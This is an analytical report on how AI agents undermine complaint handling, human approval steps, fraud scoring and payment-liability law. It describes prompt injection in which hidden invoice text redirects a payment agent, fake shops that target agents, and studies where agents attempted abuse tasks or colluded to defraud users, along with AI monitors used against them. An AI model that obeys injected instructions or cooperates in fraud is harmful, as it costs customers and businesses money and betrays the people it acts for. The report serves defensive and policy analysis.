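A cap on each sender's unresolved reports would handle a flood of valid reports better. If curl accepted five at a time from each sender, Anthropic would have to decide which of its 45 mattered most. The cap would inconvenience a few very productive researchers, though the project could raise it for those with good records. As with tickets, the cap works only if one sender can't pose as many, so it may require proof of identity.

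Asking for identity can exclude the wrong people. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested this in a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults. Pew asked participants for their names and addresses and searched for them in a voter database. Dropping everyone it couldn't match removed 64% of the sample and made the remaining data slightly worse. Only 3% of people who withheld their details said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, a sign of bogus answering, compared with 12% of those who gave them.

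Many honest people had evidently kept their details private, while some dishonest people had given details that matched a real voter. People reporting a security flaw or complaining about an employer may have even better reasons to stay anonymous. A personhood credential could help them because it doesn't reveal a name.

Automated sorting has a similar drawback. In the same survey, a commercial screening service flagged 48% of participants, while four trap questions, such as whether the participant had visited the International Space Station, flagged only 18%. Both methods cut the share of participants who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 2% or less. The service did slightly better on written answers, but it may have rejected many honest people. The trap questions are not a reliable replacement, because Westwood's AI respondent never claimed to have done anything impossible.

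An office that sorts complaints by how well they are written would favour people whose agents write for them over people who write their own. It would do better to sort by the amount of money at stake and the evidence attached, and to have staff read a random sample of the complaints its software rejects. Automated sorting would then help staff find urgent cases even when most complaints were valid.

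### The good claims that effort kept out

All these remedies rest on the assumption that the queue was about the right length before. Critics of that assumption point out that the effort of complaining never screened claims by merit. Writing a complaint is easier for someone with free time, good English and confidence with officials. A person who works two jobs, or has a disability that makes forms difficult, may have a better claim and never make it. Therefore, some of the growth in complaints after people get agents will come from grievances that already existed. Likewise, the 629 flaws that maintainers have patched were in the software before Anthropic's models found them.

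Supporters of the old friction can reply that an office could judge how much people cared by the effort they made. If a complaint takes an hour to write, 300 of them suggest that something has gone badly wrong, but the same number may reflect only mild annoyance if agents wrote them in seconds. The office does lose that information, but it can ask directly about the harm and check the answers against its own records.

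Suppose a bank wrongly charges 10,000 customers £20 each. When complaining takes an hour, 300 of them complain. The bank spends £30 handling each complaint and refunds £20, which costs it £15,000 in total, and it keeps the other customers' £194,000. If agents write the complaints, perhaps 6,000 customers complain, and handling them one by one would cost £300,000 including refunds. The bank could instead refund all 10,000 customers without waiting for complaints, which would cost £200,000. Charging a deposit or fee to complain would also reduce the number of complaints, but most of the customers would never get their £20 back.

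## Does an approval still show that a person decided?

When an agent does the searching, writing and form-filling, a company can still ask a person to approve the result. But the bank or shop receives only a click, a code or a fingerprint match. It has to assume that somebody was there, read the request and would have refused a bad one.

### Three approval steps

Under a bank's dual control, one employee enters a payment and another checks it against the invoice or instruction before releasing it. This guards against typing errors as well as theft. The bank assumes that both employees are at work, that the second has time to check, and that they judge the payment independently.

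Independence is the hardest of these to guarantee. In August 2020 three people approved a Citibank transfer to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. They meant to send about $7.8 million in interest, but the bank also sent almost $900 million of its own money. A federal judge in New York found in 2021 that all three had misunderstood the same setting in the payment software, so the extra approvals didn't catch the mistake.

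Strong customer authentication is the European and UK legal requirement to confirm many electronic payments with two independent proofs of identity. One might be something the customer knows, such as a password, and the other something they have, such as a phone, or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must also tell the customer the amount and the payee, and make the confirmation invalid if either changes.

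The bank can verify that the right phone and fingerprint were used, but not that the customer read the amount. Even a customer who reads every word may approve the wrong payment because a fraudster has lied to them. The FCA and PSR, two UK financial regulators, counted about 126,000 claims over such scams between October 2024 and June 2025.

An agent uses a permission prompt to ask its user whether it may take a step, such as running a command or paying for an order. The company that makes the agent decides when these prompts appear, and users can often switch them off.

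| Approval step | Assumption about attention | Assumption about presence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual control | The second employee has time to check and judges independently | Two different people are at work |
| Strong customer authentication | The customer reads the amount and the payee | The customer is there at the time of payment |
| Permission prompt | The user understands each step and keeps reading | The user is at the screen whenever the agent asks |

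### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares. The trader typed that amount into the quantity field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what the trader saw next. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and the rest were soft warnings, which they could. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without noticing the mistake. Two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up, for final confirmation, showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

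Automatic checks removed another $7 billion, and the trading system began selling the remaining $189 billion in small pieces, to be spread over the day. During the selling, other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order, after the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) added £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

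The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override many warnings at once without scrolling down or reading them. The case shows that a person can approve a disastrous order with the decisive number on the screen. The desk watching such trades that morning was covering for another team and escalated none of the 284 information alerts that the order produced. The case isn't direct evidence of fatigue, because the FCA didn't find that the trader was tired and the error happened before nine in the morning.

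People can stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured this with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Participants paid less attention as the warnings repeated, and their attention recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment on people's own phones, participants increasingly ignored warnings about what apps could access. Their compliance fell much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

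However, people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users continued past about a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fake sites, but past 70% of warnings that a connection might be insecure. Firefox users continued past only a third of that browser's connection warnings, so a warning's design probably matters as well as how often people see it.

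### A reviewer with 14.4 seconds

Dual control has depended on the first employee being slow. If a clerk enters 100 payments in an eight-hour day, the colleague who releases them has almost five minutes to check each one. If agents prepare 2,000 payments instead, the same colleague has 14.4 seconds for each, working without a break. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 58 words, and many invoices are longer than that.

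The reviewer also has to spend longer on doubtful payments. If 100 of the 2,000 payments need three minutes each, they take up five hours of an eight-hour day, leaving 5.7 seconds for each of the other 1,900. If every payment needed two minutes, the bank would need more than eight reviewers. A single reviewer could check only 240 payments, leaving 1,760 unread.

The bank could use a second agent to release the payment, which would remove the time limit but might also remove the independence. Two agents built on the same AI model may misread an invoice in the same way, much as the three people at Citibank all made the same mistake. Prompt injection could also mislead both if they read the same document. A second agent would be more useful if it compared the payment with a separate record, such as the supplier's verified bank details.

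### How people answer an agent's prompts

The best public figures on permission prompts come from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic published the figure while replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the prompts' weaknesses.

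A 97% approval rate could mean that people are careless or that nearly everything they were asked to approve was harmless. In a more informative experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

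The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. That might explain the low overall rate, but not why it fell during a session. The fall was most likely due to habituation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users approve every harmless request and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About 0.86 in 1,000 approved requests will then be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before review. If users refuse only 5% of the dangerous requests, the figure is 0.95. A company that treats such an approval as proof of a decision is relying on a step that hardly changes the odds that a request is dangerous.

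Many users skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how these habits change with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong, but The Decoder, a news site, wrote that they don't intervene much more often. The interruption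 rate nearly doubled, though experienced users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns.

Users can supervise a task that takes several minutes by watching it and interrupting if it goes wrong. A purchase can be over in a second, so the customer needs a delay to have time to interrupt it.

There is much less public evidence on how people confirm agents' purchases than on how they approve coding agents' actions, and the coding figures may not apply to purchases. In Anthropic's February data, software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions and e-commerce no more than a few percent. A shopper may read a $400 request more carefully than a programmer reads the sixtieth command of the day, because the shopper's own money is at stake. But if an agent asks about milk and bread every week, the shopper could easily get used to approving requests without reading them carefully.

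### Can a customer authenticate in advance?

The customer who sent an agent to find running shoes for under $100 couldn't have confirmed the shop and the price at the start, because nobody knew them yet. If the agent finds a pair while the customer is asleep and the bank requires a new confirmation, the agent has to wait and the offer may end.

UK law treats consent and authentication as separate questions, and consent is the easier one. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, explains that a customer can consent in advance and needn't approve every payment. It is harder to decide what the customer consented to. RUSI imagines a small business whose agent pays routine invoices under £1,000, until a fraudulent invoice tricks it into paying the wrong account. The owner had agreed that the agent could pay invoices,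 but not necessarily that it could follow a fraudster's instructions. Permission to pay known suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay, and RUSI finds the rules unclear about which of these a customer gives when setting up an agent.

Authentication is harder to give in advance. Freshfields notes that UK and EU rules require it when a user initiates an electronic payment. The bank must tie an online confirmation to an amount and a payee, so the rules work best when the customer has already chosen what to buy and from whom.

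Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* discusses two possible ways round this. The customer could authenticate once, when setting up the agent, and authorise it to act from then on. Or the customer could use an existing exemption for trusted beneficiaries, which lets people list payees they don't want to confirm again. The exemption could suit an agent that reorders groceries from one supermarket, but not one that searches the web for the cheapest shoes. Either method would have to meet the requirements "in substance as well as form".

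Another exemption lets banks in the EU skip the check for online payments of up to €30. It runs out after five such payments in a row or €100 in total, depending on which limit the bank uses, so an agent that makes many small payments would soon need its customer to complete the check again.

Subscriptions are a partial precedent. A customer authenticates when signing up, and the company then takes each payment without asking. But the customer has already chosen that company, while the shopping agent is still looking for one. The UK also used to make customers who let an outside app read their bank data authenticate every 90 days. The FCA ended this because it put people off, according to FStech's *UK watchdog scraps 90-day reauthentication rule for Open Banking*. Customers still authenticate when they first connect the app. This precedent is weaker, since reading a balance is much less risky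 than spending it.

The law firm Pinsent Masons expects transactions by agents to need new rules on consent and authorisation. That seems right for agents that choose the shop, but banks may be able to use the existing exemptions for an agent that buys from one named shop.

### The law in December 2026

The EU is replacing its payment rules with a new directive, known as PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted both on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. This was the Council's first-reading position, which Parliament then votes on under the EU's usual procedure. Until the new rules take effect, banks must follow the 2015 directive and its technical standards, which EU lawmakers wrote long before customers had agents.

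The UK government plans to move the requirements for strong customer authentication out of legislation so that the FCA can set its own rules. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, attributes the plan to an earlier review's finding that the technical standards reduced fraud but made payments burdensome for customers. The Treasury wants the new rules to focus on outcomes. In principle, a bank could then satisfy them by showing that its method keeps fraud low, even if the customer doesn't confirm each payment.

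The consultation also asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for payments by agents. It closed on 6 October, according to the law firm Linklaters. Another proposal would give payment companies a right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments. The Treasury intends this for recurring payments from bank accounts, but it would also suit an agent that buys repeatedly within limits.

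The FCA has moved towards writing specific rules for agents. In March it said it would consider whether agent payments needed new or different regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) called a notable step beyond its usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology. In July it published the Mills Review, which its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills (FCA, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, 2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, one of the review's conclusions is that customers need to be able to give agents authority that is limited, revocable and verifiable. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

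The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, says what companies should do in the meantime. They should work out how to identify an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

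This leaves the decision to each bank for now. One bank could accept an agent's payment under an exemption while another requires the customer to confirm it, and customers might not find out until a purchase fails.

### Fewer approvals, spending limits or a delay

If people stop reading approval requests because there are too many, a company could ask for fewer approvals that each cover more. An agent might present a week's shopping as one list instead of asking about each of forty items separately. Anthropic's figures give this idea some support. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts.

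That is a large difference, but it doesn't show that people are better at finding dangers in plans. A plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject it because they would prefer another approach. The Citigroup trader's final confirmation was also a single summary with the correct total, but it didn't stop the error. It came straight after a pop-up with 711 warnings, so it might have worked better if such requests had been rare.

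A spending limit doesn't need anyone's attention at the time of the purchase. At Citigroup, the two hard blocks stopped more than half the value of the mistaken order after the trader had overridden every soft warning. But somebody has to choose the limit well. Citigroup allowed up to $2 billion for each item in an order, which the FCA considered too high to be effective. The London desk also had no hard limit on the whole order, although the New York desk had used one since 2013.

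Delaying a transaction gives people time to change their minds. Citigroup's system was selling gradually, so the trader could still cancel almost all of the order after 14 minutes. UK payment companies can hold some payments for up to 72 hours, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer and need time to make contact. A routine delay on agents' purchases would apply even without suspicion. It would be a nuisance for people buying concert tickets, and it would protect only customers who look at their pending purchases.

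Suppose an attacker takes control of a shopping agent that then tries to make ten purchases of $200 in one day:

| Control | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| The customer approves each purchase, refuses a bad one 13.6% of the time and stops the agent after the first refusal | About $980 |
| The agent may spend up to $300 a day without approval | $200 |
| The same limit, plus an overnight delay during which half of customers notice and cancel | $100 |

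The first row uses the testers' rate for dangerous commands, and shoppers might do much better. It also assumes that each request is a separate chance to notice a problem. This favors approvals, because somebody who has stopped reading will probably miss several in a row. If customers refused half of the bad purchases, their expected loss would fall to about $200, the same as with the limit.

The limit works less well when an honest customer wants a $900 sofa, or when the agent buys $200 shoes in the wrong size. The sofa needs an approval, but a rare one that the customer has some reason to read. The shoes are within the limit, so that mistake needs a delay or a free return. Most households would therefore be sensible to combine a modest limit for routine shopping, an approval for anything above it, and a delay before the first payment to an unfamiliar shop. However, the evidence for this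 combination comes from share trading and programming, and customers may respond differently.

### What trial would show which works

A bank or digital wallet could test these arrangements on customers who already use agents, assigning volunteers at random to four groups. The first would approve every purchase, and the second would approve one list of purchases a week. The third would have a spending limit and approve only purchases above it. The fourth would have a day to cancel each purchase before it went through.

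The volunteers would agree beforehand that the agent might occasionally attempt a purchase they hadn't asked for, such as an item in the wrong size or an order from an unknown shop. If a volunteer approved one, the bank would cancel it before money moved. These test purchases would have to be rare, because people who expect a test every day would read more carefully than usual. Half of each group could receive one in the first week and the other half after six months, when habits had formed.

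If the true rates at which customers stopped the test purchases were 14% in one group and 25% in another, a trial with about 200 people per group at each stage would detect the difference four times in five. That trial would need about 1,600 people in total. It should also include test purchases of different sizes, since a limit will stop a $900 order but not a $20 one.

The bank would count the money that the test purchases would have cost, the wanted purchases that failed or came too late, and the time customers spent approving purchases. It would also record how many customers turned their control off or raised their limit, since a control that people abandon in the first month won't protect them later.

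The comparison after six months matters most. If customers who approved a weekly list still stopped most of the bad purchases by then, banks could reasonably treat such an approval as evidence of a decision. If the share they stopped had fallen to 5%, the rate Anthropic's testers managed late in a session, banks should rely on limits and delays rather than treat the click as proof that the customer wanted the purchase.

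## Does a transaction still reveal one person's intention?

Banks and shops accept most payments without asking the customer anything. They rely on a fraud score, which assumes that an account belongs to one person whose wishes change slowly. Agents can break this assumption. A customer who starts using an agent may shop very differently while still wanting the same things. An attacker who takes control of that agent can change what it buys while the account, card and device stay the same.

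### How a fraud score works

1. The bank or shop collects facts about the customer's history, such as usual amounts and delivery addresses, and about the current session, such as the device, its location and the time spent choosing.
2. A statistical model compares those facts with past payments. Its developers trained it on payments that they had labelled honest or fraudulent, mostly according to whether customers later disputed them.
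3. The model estimates the probability of fraud.
4. The company compares the estimate with its thresholds. It might accept an order below 2%, have staff review one between 2% and 10%, and refuse anything higher.

Suppose one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 999. If unfamiliar devices are ten times as common among fraudulent orders as among honest ones, seeing one raises the odds to 10 to 999. Each additional signal multiplies the odds again, though real models also allow for signals that tend to occur together. The figures below are invented.

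| Signal | Effect on the odds if only people shop | Effect if honest and fraudulent agents look alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar device | × 10 | × 1 |
| Location far from the delivery address | × 4 | × 1 |
| No browsing before checkout | × 3 | × 1 |
| All three together | × 120 | × 1 |
| Resulting chance of fraud | 10.7% | 0.1% |

An honest customer's agent, running in a distant data centre, could easily show all three signals. A shop that scored it as a person would refuse the order. If the shop recognised agents and ignored these signals, it would accept the order, but it would also discard the evidence against a thief's agent and give that agent a score of 0.1%.

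The purchase itself still provides some evidence. If sending an expensive phone to a new address is 30 times as common in fraudulent orders as in legitimate ones, the thief's order gets a fraud score of 2.9% and a member of staff reviews it.

### Orders that look too clean

In *What is Agentic Commerce Fraud?*, Signifyd, which sells fraud protection to shops, describes a customer who has bought home goods from one retailer for years. The customer usually compares several products, then buys one or two. When an agent starts shopping for the customer, the session becomes much shorter, with no browsing, and the payment succeeds at the first attempt. The shop's software can't determine why the pattern has changed, so it sends the order for manual review, which delays a loyal customer's purchase.

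Some purchases leave no human session to examine. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026), a blog post by another vendor, describes what Banco Santander called Europe's first live payment made entirely by an agent. In March 2026 the agent chose a shop, presented a working Visa credential and bought a book without manual input from the customer.

Signifyd also observes that risky orders may now look unusually clean, with none of the retries and failed payments that used to expose fraudsters. This is plausible but hard to use, because orders from honest agents are also clean, as are those from people who know exactly what they want. A clean order would be suspicious only if fraudulent agents produced more of them than honest agents did, and Signifyd gives no figures on this.

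It recommends watching for changes in what a customer buys, how much they spend and where the goods go, then connecting these with later refunds and disputes. This approach still assumes that the customer has a steady purpose, but looks for it in the purchases rather than in how the customer shops. Even that evidence could weaken if agents search more widely than people do, because someone who has always bought from one shop might soon buy from five without any change in what they want.

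### What is known about error rates

Neither Signifyd nor Rolfe, whose article presents Chargebacks911's case about false declines, says how many agents' orders are fraudulent or how many honest ones shops refuse. According to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, American Express has completed "thousands" of agent payments in tests with partners, but the article gives no error rates.

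Even thousands of payments would be too few to measure the fraud rate precisely. If American Express had made 5,000 and found five of them fraudulent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.23%. Payments arranged with partners also don't attract the criminals who would target a popular service.

False declines may cost a shop more than the orders it refuses. Rolfe suggests that agents could learn where their purchases succeed and stop recommending shops that often refuse them. An agent company could steer all its customers away from a shop after a few failures, whereas a person refused once may try again next month.

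Agents' mistakes could also distort the fraud models. Suppose agents place 100,000 orders, of which 100 are fraudulent and 1,000 are for the wrong item. If a fifth of the customers who got the wrong item tell their bank that they never authorised the purchase, the bank may record 200 mistakes as fraud. Two-thirds of its examples of agent fraud would then be mislabelled, and a model trained on them would learn to refuse agents that had misunderstood their customers. Banks could avoid this by recording "the agent made a mistake" as a separate reason for a dispute.

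### A genuine account with somebody else's purpose

An attacker can use prompt injection to change the purpose of a payment without having the customer's password. An AI model reads both its user's request and any emails or web pages as text, and it may mistake part of an email for an instruction. In RUSI's example of the small business whose agent pays invoices, a fraudster hides text in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details. The owner never clicks a malicious link or sees the payment.

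The bank may see the right account, a familiar device and the agent the customer chose. Checking identity at login doesn't help, because the agent encounters the attacker's text later. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, says identity checks only at login are holding banks back. She recommends adding probabilistic AI monitoring and pooling information across the industry. In RUSI's example, the payee may be the best clue, because the payment would name a familiar supplier but go to an unfamiliar account.

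An agent can also lose its user's money while doing exactly what the user wanted. Visa warns of counterfeit shops designed to look attractive to agents. RUSI gives a case of a chatbot recommending fake shops, though not of an agent paying them. After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed, fraudsters set up copies of it. Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, found in June that ChatGPT sometimes listed these copies when people asked it where to shop. The same fake shop could defraud both a customer who wanted those shoes and an agent that faithfully tried to buy them.

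Banks face a similar problem in scams where a fraudster persuades the customer to send the money. Digital Transactions (2026) observes that the banks that dealt well with these scams built up a broader view of each customer's behaviour over time. Prompt injection may be easier to stop in one respect, because the owner of a redirected agent hasn't heard the fraudster's story, whereas a customer who believes it may insist that the payment is right. The owner has a good chance of noticing the mistake if the bank asks about the unfamiliar account, provided it asks such questions rarely enough that people still read them.

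### Whether agents refuse to commit fraud

A fraudster who runs an agent doesn't need to redirect it if it will obey a dishonest request. In October 2025 hCaptcha tested browser agents on 20 abuse scenarios. It reported that the agents attempted nearly all of them, and that when they failed, it was usually because they lacked a tool, not because a safeguard stopped them. That result is now more than a year old, and hCaptcha sells defences against bots, so it benefits if sites fear agents. Arkose's more recent tests found that Muse and Instinct refused some requests, but those tests concerned ordinary errands and the safeguards sometimes failed.

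In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instructed AI models to defraud others on a simulated social platform, and nearly all the models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, refused 0.3% of the time. The exception was Llama 3.1 405B, which often chose to do nothing. Newer models may refuse more often, but a bank can't rely on that, since fraudsters choose which model to use.

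### One purpose behind many accounts

Ren and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents would cooperate in fraud. Their standard simulation had 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudulent agents, all played by AI models. The fraudulent agents could post, comment and send private messages, and they succeeded when an ordinary user agreed to transfer money. When DeepSeek-R1 ran the fraudulent agents, they defrauded 41% of the ordinary users if they could coordinate privately and 17% if they couldn't.

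Ten accounts that seem independent can serve a single plan, which also challenges the assumption that each account has its own purpose. Ren and colleagues made the fraudulent agents as active as ordinary users, so counting actions alone would not have exposed them. Links between accounts were more revealing. When DeepSeek-R1 ran the fraudulent agents, 41% of ordinary users dealt privately with two or more of them, compared with 6% when the weaker DeepSeek-V3 did.

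The researchers tried three defences against DeepSeek-V3, which defrauded 15% of ordinary users if nobody intervened:

| Defence | Share of ordinary users defrauded |
| --- | --- |
| Warning labels on posts and private chats | 10% |
| An AI monitor that banned suspicious accounts | 3% |
| All ordinary users sharing warnings with each other | 2% |

The monitor, which read public posts and comments, caught 74.5% of the fraudulent agents and banned none of the 100 honest users. That is encouraging, but with so few honest users, the true error rate could still be up to about 3%, which would be far too high on a platform where fraudsters are rare.

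The ordinary users in the simulation were also AI models, and the share defrauded fell from 11% to 1% when a stronger model played them. The simulation shows that agents can coordinate a fraud and that coordination helps them, but its percentages don't predict how many people they would deceive.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments in the United States

A customer's right to a refund for a fraudulent payment usually depends on whether the law considers the payment authorised. The main US rules for debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts are the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If a thief uses a lost card and the customer tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss,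 the customer owes at most $50.

An important exception applies to people the customer has given access to. If you lend your nephew your debit card for groceries and he buys a games console, the transfer counts as authorised unless you had already told the bank that he may no longer use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, warns that customers may similarly be liable for their AI agents' mistakes.

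The comparison with the nephew is not exact, because Regulation E's exception concerns a person, and software isn't one. Suppose an attacker redirects an agent into transferring $400. The rules permit at least three arguments:

- The customer gave access to the company that runs the agent. The company counts as the person with access, so the transfer is authorised and the customer loses $400.
- The agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit decided about Comet under a different law. The customer therefore made the transfer and loses $400.
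- The attacker started the transfer by redirecting the agent, and the customer never gave the attacker access. The transfer is unauthorised and the bank refunds most or all of it.

The third argument seems closest to what happened, but a court might find that a customer who gives software broad control of an account has accepted this risk. Colliander (2026) writes in *Bankerna* that no regulator or court has yet decided whether an agent counts as someone the customer has given access to.

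If an agent misreads its user and buys shoes in the wrong size, no attacker is involved and the customer receives the shoes, so the purchase is hard to call unauthorised under any of these arguments. The customer would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or the card network's dispute rules.

### The two routes to a refund in the UK

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment promptly. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse many authorised bank transfers that fraudsters trick people into making, up to £85,000 per claim.

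RUSI explains why the redirected invoice payment fits neither route well. The bank can argue that the owner authorised it by letting the agent settle invoices. The owner can then argue that it was a scam, but the rules describe a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer". They don't address a fraudster who deceives only the consumer's software. For an invoice of £900, the classification would matter a great deal:

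| Classification | What the business could recover |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised | At least £865, unless it was grossly negligent |
| Authorised, but a scam covered by the rules | At least £800, unless it was grossly negligent |
| Authorised, and not covered | Possibly nothing |

The owner did the same thing in all three rows. Regulators could narrow the gap by defining a scam to include deceiving an agent that acts for a consumer. That would help with injected instructions and fake shops, but not when an agent buys the wrong thing without being deceived.

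### What the banks' terms add

Some US banks have tried to settle this question by contract. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that from 24 November the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as the customer's own. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes stronger wording from the agreement itself, under which the bank treats such transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" and doesn't check them further. The customer is responsible even if the agent acted on manipulated information, which would include prompt injection.

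The bank already had a similar rule for human helpers. Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer authorises all of an appointed helper's actions, "including those you did not want or intend". This authorisation lasts until the bank has had a reasonable chance to act on a notice that the appointment is over. But each human helper enrols under a separate username, and the bank offers tools for limiting what some helpers can do. The bank has no comparable way to limit an agent that uses the customer's own login.

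Customers must also revoke an agent's access in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. Colliander cites American Banker's finding that Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to link liability to such evidence. A spokesperson said customers can grant and revoke access outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a reasonable concern, but customers may not have a record either. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop, but it continues.

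Other banks have taken similar positions. JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October to make customers bear the losses if they give an outside AI access, even when the AI does something unintended. Under Citi's new terms, customers bear the loss even if criminals hack the AI tool, though the terms don't apply to the bank's own agents, according to Colliander.

These contracts can't override the law, and both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge this in their terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, and a bank can't increase a consumer's liability under Regulation E by showing that the consumer was careless. If a court accepted that a redirected agent's transfer was unauthorised, the bank would have to refund the consumer regardless of its agreement. Businesses don't have this protection, because Regulation E covers only personal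 accounts. Even consumers who are entitled to a refund may never ask for it if they read that using an agent is "AT YOUR OWN RISK".

### American Express's cover for agents' errors

By contrast, Luke Gebb, head of innovation at American Express, told American Banker that the company would cover errors involving the agent. The company made the promise alongside developer tools that register agents, analyse the customer's intent and check what is in the basket.

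American Express is better placed than most banks to do this because it issues the card, runs the network and signs up the shops. It can compare the customer's instructions with the basket, whereas a bank that only issues the card may see little more than a total. The cost of the cover depends on how often purchases go wrong, which is unknown. If one purchase in 500 went wrong and the average loss was $100, the cover would cost 20 cents per purchase. At one in 20 it would cost $5, which few card companies would want to pay.

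The article doesn't define "error", so it's unclear whether the cover includes a purchase that matched a vague request but disappointed the customer. Visa guarantees that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised charges, but a purchase an agent makes by mistake may count as authorised and so fall outside the guarantee.

Customers could lose even these voluntary protections if their agents pay in other ways. The Consumer Bankers Association says card networks fund the protections through fees charged to merchants. It warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose new payment systems, some based on cryptocurrency, with lower fees but weaker protection. Banks have an interest in keeping customers on cards because they earn money from them, but the risk is real because an agent told only to find the lowest price has no reason to account for a refund the customer may never need.

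### What banks and consumers want

Banks argue that they shouldn't be liable for software they didn't choose and can't inspect. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it is clear who is liable, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Banks also have a commercial reason for caution. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, which would benefit customers but cost the banks money.

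The Consumer Bankers Association considers immediate changes to the law unlikely and possibly unnecessary. It suggests that banks, shops and agent developers agree on private rules, as the card networks did. But it also credits the 1978 Act with giving people the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments. By the same reasoning, customers may not trust agents with their money until someone guarantees to cover their losses.

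Civic Shout's *Tell Big Banks*, a consumer petition to five US banks, asks them to require explicit approval before an agent moves money, let customers revoke access immediately, and investigate unauthorised transactions promptly under clear procedures. The approval requirement is close to Bank of America's policy and could work against the customers it is meant to protect. If customers approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do, the bank will have a record of consent to many of the payments they later regret.

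The other demands are stronger. Immediate revocation would work best if each agent had its own credential from the bank, because both sides would then have the same record of when the customer cancelled it. That shared record would make Wells Fargo's rule about evidence mostly unnecessary.

Neither position gives much responsibility to the company that makes the agent, although that company is best able to make the agent harder to redirect. The UK's scam rules are a possible model. They normally require the bank that receives a scam payment to cover half the reimbursement, which gives it a reason to keep fraudsters from opening accounts. Regulators could make agent companies bear a similar share of losses from prompt injection. Some small companies might leave the market, but the rest would have a financial reason to improve their agents' security.

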